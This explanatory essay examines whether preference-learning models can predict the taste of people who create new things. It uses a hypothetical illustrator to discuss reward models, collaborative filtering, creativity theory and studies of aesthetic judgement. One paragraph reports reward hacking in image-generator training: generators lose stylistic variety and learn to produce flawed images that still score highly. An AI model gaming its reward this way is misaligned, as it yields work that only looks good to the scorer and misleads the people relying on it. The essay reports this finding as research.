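# Limits of Learning the Preferences of People Who Create New Things

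## Learning a taste from choices, and people who make new things

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses the choices, ratings or edits a person or group has already made to predict what they will prefer. Streaming services use it to order films, and AI companies use it to train chatbots and image generators. The method assumes that past choices help predict future ones, which is a much safer assumption for someone picking a film from a catalogue than for someone whose work is making things that do not exist yet.

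An illustrator who designs book covers might have an AI assistant with a record of 200 choices she has made between pairs of images, such as a muted palette over a bright one. Nearly all of these choices were for crime novels, with flat colour and heavy type. A publisher then sends her a book of poems and wants a cover unlike anything she has made, and the assistant has to propose one. The 200 choices are good evidence about her next crime cover, but it is harder to say how much they reveal about what she would want for the poetry cover.

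Two hundred ratings is a realistic number for learning a taste. The image-generation company Midjourney builds taste profiles from users' ratings. Its *Profiles and Moodboards* puts the minimum at 40 ratings, describes a profile as "fairly stable by 200", and adds that 2,000 still improve it. Stability here means only that further ratings of the same sort change the profile little, so a stable profile could still be wrong about a kind of work the user hasn't rated, such as paper collage.

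### From comparisons to a score

Comparisons go in and a scoring function comes out. Each record has three parts: the brief, the image the illustrator chose and the image she rejected. The scoring function, usually written $r$, takes a brief and an image and returns one number. To connect those numbers to choices, most systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two covers A and B that answer the same brief,

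$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where the left-hand side is the probability that she prefers A to B. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.69, a 69% chance that she picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The model therefore leaves room for inconsistency: with a gap of 0.8, she should pick B roughly three times in ten.

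Training learns the scores from her choices. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts $r$ to make the choices she made as probable as possible. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if she picked A and 1.17 if she picked B, and the training algorithm shifts the scores further if she picked B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences. In current systems, $r$ is a neural network that reads the image itself, so it returns a number for any image, including one that resembles nothing in the record.

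Only differences between scores mean anything. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so 1.2 and 0.4 are equivalent to 101.2 and 100.4. A score therefore cannot show whether the illustrator would accept either cover. She may have disliked both and clicked on the one she disliked less. This limitation matters for people who make things, because "neither" is often the judgement that leads them to make something else, and a plain two-way comparison cannot record it. It may matter less for training a generator. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the scores need only put the options in the right order, and that ordinary classifiers can do this as well.

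The formula also relies on assumptions about the person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the gap between two numbers affects the choice, and each comparison is independent of the others. The illustrator's preferences could easily violate the first. Suppose she prefers A to B for its lettering, B to C for its colour, and C to A for its composition. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then produces the closest pattern that a Bradley–Terry model can express. They tested this on artificial data with known true preferences. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fit the model and 6.6 when they did not. Most of the 6.6-point error would remain however much data they added.

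People who revise for a living produce many pairs in which the winning option is an edited version of the losing one. Pukdee and colleagues count such pairs as a warning sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. The model's form is guaranteed to hold when the two options are produced independently of each other, given the brief, but an edited version depends on the original.

Which comparisons the record contains also matters. In another experiment, the same researchers took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of text responses, trained a scoring function on each set, and tested all four on the same material. The function trained on comparisons from the same source as the test agreed with the test labels 82% of the time. Two functions trained on mainly safety-related comparisons agreed 74% and 75% of the time. The labels came from another model, so these figures measure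 agreement with that model, not with people. All four datasets at least consisted of answers to written prompts, whereas the illustrator's assistant has no comparisons that resemble the cover it must now propose.

### From a score to a new image

A reward model is a learned scoring function of this kind, used to evaluate the output of an AI system. The simplest way to steer a generator with one is to produce fifty candidate covers, score them all and show the illustrator the top three. The more powerful way is to change the generator itself. Over many rounds, the generator produces images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring images more probable. When the scores derive from people's judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

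Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes how Surge, a company that supplies human feedback to AI laboratories, gathers the judgements. Poets read pairs of AI-written poems side by side, and rate and comment on each poem. Designers might do the same with homepage layouts. Nick Heiner of Surge points out that the result also depends on the taste of the people who run the exercise, since they write the instructions, select the experts and decide whose ratings count more.

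A reward model that pools many people's ratings will mostly capture what those people share. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, an analysis of 317 million judgements of texts. Their equation puts personal preference in the same leftover term as noise, so whatever is peculiar to the illustrator would end up there. A personalised reward model is meant to recover it by making the score depend on who is judging. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) takes the most direct approach, with a separate Bradley–Terry model for each user.

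Commercial tools already offer something similar. Midjourney's *Personalization* page, written for an older version of the product, explains that users rank pairs of images and the generator then draws on their preferences. A setting from 0 to 1,000 (default 100) controls how strongly those preferences apply. In 2026, Midjourney's *Version 8.2* announced that personalisation would "understand" a user's taste much better, especially with many ratings, but included no measurements.

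Training an image generator to score highly on a reward model can reduce the variety and quality of its images. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how several training methods changed the image generator FLUX. With one method, Flow-GRPO, the score from the reward model rose from 0.310 to 0.367, while a measure of how many artistic styles the generator could cover fell by about three quarters, from 0.179 to 0.044. Even when prompts asked for black-and-white or dimly lit pictures, the generator produced the same glossy look as it did for other prompts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generators also learn to produce unrealistic or flawed images that score highly.

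This is especially awkward for the poetry cover. An unfamiliar image may get a high score because the illustrator would love it or because the search has found a place where the scoring function is wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

### Selective taste and generative taste

A scoring function is a model of selective taste, the ability to rank existing options. People in the AI industry often mean this when they say "taste". When Anthropic called its Claude model Opus 4.7 "more tasteful", a spokesperson explained to Axios (*AI's taste test*, 2026) that the model's outputs were closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great work. Selective taste can be a whole career. In *Why We Like Things* (2026), the essayist Celine Nguyen quotes the record producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and that people pay him for his confidence in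 his taste. She also observes that generative AI is making office work more like Rubin's, shifting it from production to selection and curation.

Generative taste guides a person in making new options, and may change as they make them. The illustrator uses it when she abandons a composition halfway through, or decides that a smudge is better than the line she meant to draw. Raj Nandan Sharma argues that the difference matters a good deal, because important work came from people contending with materials, budgets and collaborators. He thinks a person who only curates becomes a narrow and eventually fragile part of the process. His argument is about what people should want to do. Whether a machine can learn generative taste from past choices is a separate question, which depends on what makes the taste generative. There are at least three possibilities.

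She may produce an option she was never offered. Suppose she answers the poetry brief by cutting the cover out of white paper and photographing it in low side light, so that the shadows form the title. This is an unprecedented option, meaning that it differs from everything she has judged in a respect that matters to the judgement. Her 200 choices were all between flat images, and if no pair differed in its shadows, her choices don't show what she thinks of shadows. The scoring function will return a number for the paper cover, but that number depends on whatever the cover shares with the crime novels. There is also a search problem, because even a flawless scoring function could rank the paper cover highly only after a person or a generator had come up with it.

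The value of an option may also depend on what she has already seen and made. Suppose the record includes twenty comparisons between a flat cover and a textured one. She chose flat all ten times in her first year and textured all ten times in her second, when she had made forty flat covers and was tired of them. A Bradley–Terry model with one fixed score per image fits these data best by giving the two covers equal scores, so it predicts a 50% chance of either in both years, although her choice was entirely predictable in each. Adding her history to the scoring function's inputs, alongside the brief and the image, could fix this. But each of the 200 choices came at a different point in that history, so the model needs some prior assumption about which parts of the past matter, such as how many similar covers she has made lately.

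The criteria by which she judges a cover may also change during the work. She sets out to make something quiet, but on the fourth draft the paper tears, she likes the tear, and she decides that the cover should look damaged. She now judges the first three drafts by criteria she did not have when she made them. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) calls the wider process target emergence, and gives the example of a user who asks for pictures of a modern coffee shop and realises on seeing them that she wants a quiet neighbourhood café. When criteria change in this way, earlier choices are accurate evidence of criteria that no longer apply, so collecting more of them would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

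A changing standard is harder to learn from a record of choices than dependence on history, even though any change of mind can be written mathematically as a function of everything that came before it. People tire of a palette again and again, so a long enough record will contain several examples for a model to learn from. The tear happened once, on a draft that did not exist when the assistant made its prediction. More varied comparisons would help with the paper cover, and dated ones would help with the boredom, but neither would have let the assistant predict that she would keep the tear.

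### The dispute over taste in 2026

In 2026, people in the AI industry argued openly about whether models can acquire taste. Edwin Chen, the chief executive of Surge, told Fast Company, "It is inevitable that we will get models with taste very soon." He argues that supposedly human traits, including creativity, keep turning out to be patterns that models can learn. Ben Huffman, who runs Contra, a hiring platform for creative workers that also sells their feedback to AI developers, does not believe that anyone can give a model taste. He accepts that preference data improves a model's output, but says models will never make tasteful work that is "net new", because "they just don't have a pulse". The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Nguyen interviewed, doubts that taste is "the last preserve of the human". He says language models already contain judgements of taste, from literary criticism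 to people's ratings of responses, and he attributes the talk of a human preserve to anxiety among industry leaders whose own skills are losing their value.

Chen and Huffman both sell human judgement to AI developers, but they are partly talking about different things. Models can learn selective taste from patterns in experts' ratings, and Chen's optimism is most believable there. Huffman's "net new" concerns generative taste, but a model's lack of a pulse does not explain which part of that taste it would fail to learn. Weatherby is right that models already contain shared judgements, but this is little evidence about whether they can learn one illustrator's taste or a standard she has yet to form. Even in selective taste, models were uneven in 2026. Anthropic tested how well they could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Human experts reached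 77% accuracy. The frontier models tested included releases from that summer, but only Claude Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Research proposals are very different from book covers, and the models were choosing between proposals that had already been written.

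## How a preference model reaches an option nobody has rated

An option can be new to one person or new to everyone. If Joe has never watched *Titanic*, a preference model can still predict his rating from those of the many people who have. A cover that the illustrator finished an hour ago has no ratings, so the model has to use the cover's features, such as its colours and lettering. Recommender systems use both methods, which fail in different situations.

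### Other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's ratings from the ratings of many people. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain its most successful form, matrix factorization, which they had used in winning entries for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and most cells empty. Training gives each user $u$ a list of numbers $p_u$ and each film $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length, typically 20 to 100. Each position in the list is a factor, and nobody names the factors in advance. When Koren and colleagues examined the first two factors in the Netflix data, they found that one ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from formulaic mainstream films to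 quirky independent ones.

The predicted rating is

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_i^{\top} p_u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_u$ is how far this user tends to rate above or below it, and $b_i$ is how far this film tends to. The last term multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* does 0.5 better than average and Joe is a critical viewer who rates 0.3 lower, which gives 3.9. Now add two factors, seriousness and quirkiness, with invented values. Joe likes light, quirky films, so his list is (−0.8, 0.5). *Titanic* is fairly serious and very mainstream, so its list is (0.5, −0.6). The products are −0.4 and −0.3, and the prediction drops from 3.9 to 3.2.

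Training chooses all of these numbers together, by minimising

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\kappa} \left[(r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \lVert q_i\rVert^2 + b_u^2 + b_i^2\right)\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is the set of user–film pairs with a known rating $r_{ui}$. The part multiplied by $\lambda$ penalises large values, so that the model doesn't fit every accident in the data.

A film with no ratings appears in no pair in $\kappa$. Its $q_i$ and $b_i$ are therefore missing from the sum, so any values would fit the data equally well. If training works through the ratings one at a time, the film's numbers stay at their arbitrary starting values. If the engineers apply the penalty to every film, rated or not, the numbers shrink to zero, and Joe's predicted rating becomes 3.7 − 0.3 = 3.4 for every new film, whether it is a comedy or a tragedy. This failure to learn a position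 for a new film is called the cold-start problem.

The system works out the film's position from other people's ratings. Each rating from a user whose list is already settled gives one equation in the film's unknown numbers. With two factors and $b_i$, there are three unknowns, so three noiseless ratings from people with sufficiently different tastes would determine them. With 50 factors, it would take 51 such ratings, although the penalty lets the system make a rougher guess from fewer. Joe needn't have seen anything like the film. The great strength of collaborative filtering is that it doesn't need a description of what makes an item unusual if enough people have judged it.

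*ExcUseMe* (Aharon, Anava and colleagues, 2015) names two usual remedies for the lack of ratings on new items. One is to add information about the item's content. The other is to show the item to some users and gather their ratings. The paper's method chooses those users carefully, because picking them at random is inefficient. A streaming service can gather ratings for a new film this way, although they then depend partly on what the service chose to show. This approach is much less useful to the illustrator. She could show a draft to twenty colleagues, but the assistant is supposed to help her decide what to draw before a draft exists.

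*Cold-start recommendations in Collective Matrix Factorization* (Cortes, 2018) combined ratings with descriptions of users and items, then made predictions for users and items that had a description but no ratings. These predictions were better than recommending the same things to everyone, but worse than predictions for users and items that already had ratings. Predictions were more reliable for new users than for new items. Predicting the preferences of a person who makes things is therefore the harder case, because the user is familiar but the items keep being new.

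### Attributes

The second route gives an item a position as soon as a person or program has described it. Koren and colleagues give the example of the Music Genome Project, which the internet radio service Pandora uses. A trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Pandora can then recommend the song to listeners who like songs with similar scores, even if only the analyst has heard it.

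A theory from economics explains why a model should be able to predict preferences for an option nobody has rated. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976, reprinted from a 1966 paper) assumes that goods have several characteristics in fixed proportions and that people's preferences apply to those characteristics. On this view, people prefer one train to another because they want speed, a low fare and a seat, so a new train is a new bundle of things they already care about. In the simplest version, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its characteristics, $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots$, where each $z$ describes the option and each $w$ describes the person. A model can estimate the weights from a person's ratings of existing options, then use them to value a new option from its $z$ values.

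The economist Daniel McFadden put this idea to an unusually clean test in the 1970s, and later told the story in Access Magazine. The Bay Area Rapid Transit line, or BART, was under construction around San Francisco, and McFadden set out to forecast how many people would use it. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones grows with their size and falls with the travel time between them. Such a model has little to offer on a new kind of transport. McFadden modelled individual travellers instead, using details such as the distance to a bus stop and the waiting time. The probability that a traveller picks option $i$ was

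$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

where $V_i$ is the weighted sum for option $i$ and the bottom line adds up the same expression for every option. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Trips by car and bus gave the weights for time and money, and the plans for BART gave the values to multiply them by.

McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972, surveyed a larger group in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. Officials forecast that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. BART's forecast of total ridership was also too high. It expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400, according to another Access Magazine article, written about thirty years after the line opened.

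McFadden also says that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses once BART was open. These errors must have roughly cancelled out in the total. The formula may have contributed to the overestimate of bus use, because it assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of users from every existing option. If 80% of trips are by car and 20% are by bus, a train that attracts 10% of all trips should leave 72% by car and 18% by bus. But a train is more like a bus than a car, so it will probably take a larger proportion of bus passengers than of drivers.

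BART is good evidence that attributes can be used to forecast choices about something that does not exist yet. It is weaker evidence about the illustrator, for two reasons. McFadden was predicting a share of all trips, so a mistake about one commuter could offset a mistake about another, whereas the assistant has to predict one person's choices. And although the trains were new, travellers had been choosing between saving time and saving money all their lives. BART is also one impressive success rather than one of many. Access Magazine reports that few forecasts for rail systems in other cities came close, even though McFadden's models were available, but it attributes this more to optimistic methods and motives than to the models.

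### What the record cannot settle

The illustrator's paper cover, with its title formed by shadows, shows where the attribute route runs out. Suppose that $a$ measures how well the lettering works, $b$ measures how well the colour works, and $c$ is 1 if cast shadows are part of the design and 0 if they aren't. Here are two accounts of what she values:

$$u_1 = a + b$$

$$u_2 = a + b - 5c$$

All 200 of her recorded choices were between flat images, so $c$ was always 0. Both formulas therefore give the same score for each cover in the record and the same probability for each choice she made. No method of fitting the data can favour one formula over the other, and another 20,000 comparisons between flat covers would not change that. The paper cover has $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 1$, so the first formula scores it 3 and the second scores it −2. Against a flat rival that scores 2, the first formula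 gives a 73% chance that she will choose the paper cover, and the second gives 2%.

Any weight on $c$ fits her past choices perfectly, +5 as well as −5, but a training procedure still has to return a number. If it penalises large weights, as matrix factorisation does, it will set the weight on $c$ to zero, and the assistant will behave as though she were indifferent to shadows. Zero is a specific guess about her taste, even though it looks cautious, and it results from a penalty the engineers chose for reasons unrelated to her. A Bayesian model, which keeps a range of possible weights with a probability for each, would do better here. If its initial probabilities for the shadow weight are independent of those for the lettering and colour weights, training will leave the shadow probabilities unchanged. The uncertainty will then at least be visible, which it isn't in a single score.

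An attribute can cause this trouble even when it appears in the record. Suppose that every cover she judged had either both heavy type and flat colour or neither. Her choices could then show that the two together are worth 2 points, but not how the points divide. The heavy type might be worth 2 and the flat colour nothing, or the type 5 and the colour −3. The division makes no difference for the next crime cover, but it matters for a book of poems with flat colour and thin lettering, where the colour might add nothing or subtract 3 points. Any record that comes mostly from one kind of job is likely to contain many pairs like this.

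Closing the gap often takes little data. The assistant would learn more about $c$ from one comparison between a flat cover and the same design with shadows than from all 200 choices it already has. But someone has to think of shadows before anyone can ask for that comparison.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

Every prediction about a new option relies on assumptions that can't be fully tested against the person's own choices. Some of these assumptions are reasonable in ordinary cases.

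Smoothness is the assumption that a small change in an option makes only a small change in its value. It lets a model predict what the illustrator will think of a slightly darker green. Suppose her valuation can change by at most 5 points for each unit of difference. The flat version of the paper cover scores 3 and differs from it by one unit of $c$, so the paper cover must score between −2 and 8, which permits both of the formulas above. A tighter limit would exclude the second formula, but her record contains no evidence about how fast her opinion changes as shadows are added. Smoothness also fails for small changes on the page that matter a lot to a reader, such as a missing letter in the author's name.

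To judge whether a change is small, a model needs a way to measure how alike two covers are. In current systems, a neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers and treats images with similar lists as similar. The network has usually learned to do this from a large collection of other images, so its numbers may well reflect features such as cut paper and side lighting. It might place the paper cover close to photographs of wedding stationery, but the illustrator might not see the resemblance or care about it. An assistant's developers can test on a small scale whether this measure of similarity helps predict her choices. They can leave out all of her choices about one kind of book, train the model on the rest, and see how well it predicts the ones they left out. If a model trained on her choices about crime novels can't predict her choices about cookery books, there is little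 reason to trust its predictions about poetry.

Other people's data can replace a guess about shadows with a measurement. Suppose 500 designers have compared flat covers with paper ones, and the weights they put on shadows follow a bell curve with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 69% of designers then like the shadows, and 31% would mark the cover down for them. That is a much better starting point than zero, but it is a prediction about a randomly chosen designer. It applies to her in particular only if the designers who agree with her on flat covers also agree with her on shadows. The developers could check that pattern among the 500, since they have both kinds of choice. It would be most likely to hold for things that designers broadly agree on, such as whether anyone can read the title, and least likely for the choices that make her work look different from other people's.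 If nobody has judged a cover with the new feature, there is no data from other people to use.

### Three ways of being new

A preference model relies on these assumptions more for some kinds of novelty than for others. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing style or set of rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules.

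*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) formalises exploratory and transformational creativity. The model starts from a universe $U$ of every possible thing, finished or unfinished. A set of rules $R$ defines the part of $U$ that counts as the kind of thing in question, such as a chorale in the style of Bach. Wiggins calls this part the conceptual space. A second set, $T$, describes how a particular creator gets from one idea to the next, and a third, $E$, is used to evaluate the results. An expert organist and a first-year harmony student can share $R$ for Bach chorales but have very different $T$, which is why only the organist can harmonise a melody convincingly at sight.

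A preference model is an attempt to learn $E$. In an AI assistant, the image generator serves as $T$. Separating the two is useful because some failures have nothing to do with taste. In what Wiggins calls generative uninspiration, the space contains things of value but the creator's technique never reaches them. If this is why the illustrator's assistant keeps offering dull covers, it needs a better way of searching, and a more accurate model of her preferences won't help.

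Suppose she sets heavy crime lettering over a botanical watercolour. She has judged heavy lettering and watercolours separately, but never together. A model that adds up separate attributes can score this combinational option immediately, but the score may be wrong if the parts affect each other. Let $a$ be 1 for a watercolour and $b$ be 1 for heavy lettering, and compare $a + b$ with $a + b - 3ab$. The formulas agree on every cover that has only one of the features, but on the first cover that has both, the first gives 2 and the second gives −1. The model therefore needs either an assumption that the parts don't interact or data from other people on how such parts usually combine. Adding up attributes was plausible enough for the minutes and dollars of a BART journey, but designers spend much of their time on whether parts go together.

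An exploratory option could be another flat crime cover, with lettering twice as large as any she has used. It breaks no rule of the genre, and the model already has an attribute for letter size. To predict her rating, the model relies mainly on the assumption that her preferences change smoothly with size, which is safer between sizes she has judged than beyond them. If she liked medium lettering better than small and large better than medium, a straight line would predict that she will like enormous lettering even more, but at some size she will stop preferring larger letters.

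The paper cover is transformational if one of the rules of her trade was that a cover is a flat picture with type on top. Wiggins's analysis suggests that a model trained under the old rules need not fail when the rules change. One of Boden's favourite examples is August Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had only allowed for chains. Wiggins points out that Kekulé changed $R$ and left $E$ alone. Chemists judged the ring as they judged every other structure, by whether it explained the data, and it did so better than its rivals. Wiggins also disputes Boden's view that transformation is generally the more important kind of creativity. A change of rules might allow just one new idea, and a difficult search under the old rules might find something better.

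Prediction after the rules change depends on whether the model has learned the person's standard in terms that still apply. Suppose the illustrator wants a cover to make someone browsing stop and look twice. A model that had learned this could make a useful prediction about the paper cover. A model trained on her clicks is more likely to have learned that she chooses flat colour and heavy type, because the crime covers that stopped people tended to have them. The two models would agree on her next thriller but could disagree completely about the poems, for the same reason that $u_1$ and $u_2$ did.

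Wiggins's framework is less useful when the standard changes. Wiggins uses the term aberration for cases where a creator's technique produces ideas outside the accepted rules, and proposes widening $R$ to include the valued ideas and adjusting $T$ to stop producing the others. Both steps depend on $E$ to distinguish the valued ideas from the rest. Wiggins leaves to future work how a discovery might change $E$ itself, as happened when the illustrator's paper tore and she decided that the cover should look damaged.

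### Predicting an idea that nobody has had

So far the new option has always been there to score. Some philosophers have argued that a really new idea can't be predicted at all. Karl Popper made the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), against theories such as Marx's that claim to foresee the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism*, sets it out in five steps:

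1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails in its basic aim.

The argument depends on its second step. Popper's reason for this step was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this reason convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof, and he offered a separate, more formal one. He also accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. McFadden made this kind of forecast when he predicted how many people would ride a railway that engineers had already designed.

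Alasdair MacIntyre applied similar reasoning to the social sciences. *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) argues that their subject matter lacks the predictability that scientific explanation needs. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, MacIntyre's later book *After Virtue* lists "radical conceptual innovation" as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. His example is the wheel, whose invention nobody could have predicted because anyone who described it in enough detail would have invented it.

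The same goes for the paper cover. To predict it in detail, the assistant would have to produce a description of it. Anyone with that description already has the idea and needs only scissors and a lamp to carry it out.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then of course nobody has it, but that doesn't show that any such knowledge will ever arrive. The article likens the argument to a professor telling students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers they don't know. The objection is logically fair but matters little here, because nobody doubts that illustrators sometimes have new ideas. A second objection, which the article mentions without relying on it, matters more. People can foresee something in outline without knowing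 the details, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century. An assistant might notice that the illustrator has been photographing textiles and collecting old pop-up books, and predict that her next cover will be some kind of physical object. That prediction could be correct and useful even if the assistant had not thought of shadows. So the argument limits how detailed a prediction can be before anyone has had the idea, but it doesn't rule out vaguer predictions.

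It also doesn't matter who has the idea first. Popper and MacIntyre were writing about people who predict other people, but their reasoning doesn't rule out the predictor being the inventor. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports this and gives a computer-checked confirmation of the counterexample. Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. An image generator could also come up with the paper cover. The barrier Popper described would then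 no longer apply, because there would be an image to score.

The weight on $c$ remains to be determined. The counterexample was easy to check because mathematicians had long ago fixed what would count as one, and a short calculation shows whether the map meets the conditions. No such calculation shows whether the illustrator would want the paper cover. The assistant could ask her, and McFadden reports that carefully designed questions about hypothetical choices have much improved forecasts for innovative products since the 1970s. But he also says that people's perceptions are least stable when they choose among unfamiliar things, so her answer to a description might not match her reaction to the cover itself.

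The philosopher Charles Taylor suggested a further reason for doubt in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972). He agrees with much of MacIntyre's case but attributes the unpredictability of many human events to the fact that how people understand themselves is part of what those events are. The illustrator made her 200 choices as someone who draws pictures for thrillers. If the paper cover leads her to think of herself as someone who builds things and photographs them, she may want it for a reason that did not apply to any of those choices. The assistant would not learn that reason from seeing the finished image.

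## How well individual aesthetic judgement can be predicted

The paper cover is a harder case than the ones researchers usually study. In those, a person rates some paintings or photographs, and a model predicts how the same person will rate others from the same collection. The model's predictions are usually more accurate than the average of other people's ratings, but often only slightly. Some of the remaining error arises because people don't always give the same picture the same rating twice.

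### From one formula to a weight for each person

In 1933, the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed a way to measure beauty without asking anybody:

$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

Here $M$ is an object's aesthetic measure, $O$ its order and $C$ its complexity. If two vases are equally complex and one has twice the order, it gets twice the score, whoever is looking at it. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how the field moved from formulas like this to models trained on data. The early data did not always record whether people liked a picture. A 2004 study, for example, trained a classifier to separate professional photographers' pictures from home users' pictures, using labels that recorded only who had taken them. The AVA dataset supplied human ratings on a large scale in 2012, and by 2014 researchers were using deep neural networks to predict them.

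In 2021, Kiyohito Iigaya, John O'Doherty and their colleagues published a study applying this approach to individual taste in art. According to Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, more than 1,500 volunteers rated impressionist, cubist, abstract and colour-field paintings. The researchers described each painting by low-level features, such as contrast and hue, and by high-level features that take human judgement, such as whether it looks dynamic or still. A program estimated how much each feature contributed to liking, then predicted how much a person would like paintings they had not yet seen. The method is much like Lancaster's theory of consumer goods, with contrast and dynamism in place of speed and fares.

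The program did much better than chance, and after training on paintings it could also predict which photographs of swimming pools or food people would like. But a program could beat chance just by learning that most people like Monet. O'Doherty said that the method had not explained the preferences unique to an individual. He thought these might depend on what a painting means to someone, or on their past experiences.

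One person's ratings are harder to predict than a group's average rating. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, used 477 paintings that five people had rated for beauty and for how much they liked them. Their neural network explained between 28% and 43% of the variation in the average rating, depending on the type of painting and whether people were rating beauty or liking. It did significantly worse at predicting any one person's ratings, probably because individual ratings are noisy and each person supplied too few.

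Shared taste also predicts individual judgements better for some subjects than for others. Edward Vessel and colleagues reported in 2018 that people agree less about artworks and architecture than about natural scenes. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* similarly reports that models trained on some viewers' ratings were worse at predicting other viewers' ratings for *Loving Vincent*, an animation made from oil paintings, than for *Home*. An assistant that falls back on shared taste is therefore likely to be worse at predicting what someone will think of a book cover than of a landscape photograph.

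### Different strengths or opposite directions

People rating paintings that range from abstract to figurative can disagree in several ways. They might all prefer figurative paintings, some strongly and some only slightly. Some might prefer figurative paintings and others abstract ones. Or they might be attached to particular paintings for reasons unrelated to how abstract they are. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested which pattern fits best, using ten public datasets of judgements about faces, artworks, photographs and jokes by about 20,000 people.

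For ratings, the basic model is

$$\hat r_{ki} = w_k \cdot f_i + b_k$$

where $f_i$ is a list of eight numbers describing item $i$, $w_k$ holds person $k$'s weights on those numbers, and $b_k$ adjusts for how high this person tends to rate. The product works like the one that predicted Joe's rating of *Titanic*. A neural network reads a few of the person's judgements and compresses them into four numbers, from which the model calculates the weights. Higashi compared four versions:

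- The average-taste version gives everyone the same weights.
- The reweighting version multiplies each shared weight by a positive number. A person can care more or less about abstraction than other people do, but can't prefer the opposite end of the scale.
- The reversal version lets a person's weights take any value, including the opposite sign.
- The item-by-item version also adds a personal adjustment for each particular item.

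Each version learned from nine-tenths of the people, then used a few judgements from each remaining person to predict that person's other judgements. If added freedom improves the predictions only up to a certain version, that version probably describes how people differ.

For faces, reweighting was nearly always enough. In a set of attractiveness ratings by 2,501 people, a person's ratings had a correlation of 0.590 with other people's average ratings. With 20 ratings from that person, the reweighting version's predictions reached 0.622, and allowing reversals added almost nothing. Earlier research that Higashi cites attributes about half of the variation in attractiveness judgements to personal taste, but people seem to differ in how much they care about each quality rather than in which end of the scale they prefer.

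The result was different for artworks. The main dataset, LAPIS, contains ratings by 553 people of 11,723 works in 26 styles. With 100 ratings from each person, the correlation was 0.432 for the average-taste version, 0.554 with reweighting and 0.575 with reversals. Squaring the correlations suggests that the average-taste version explained roughly 19% of the variation in a person's ratings, and the version with reversals roughly 33%.

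Higashi then estimated each person's weights directly from their ratings. People differed most in how they felt about abstract and figurative art, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population. The weights formed a single hump rather than two separate groups, and the population's weight was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero. A bell curve centred there would put 27% of people on the far side of zero. The invented designers who compared flat covers with paper ones followed the same pattern. For faces, the spread is too narrow relative to the average preference for a detectable number of people to fall on the opposite side.

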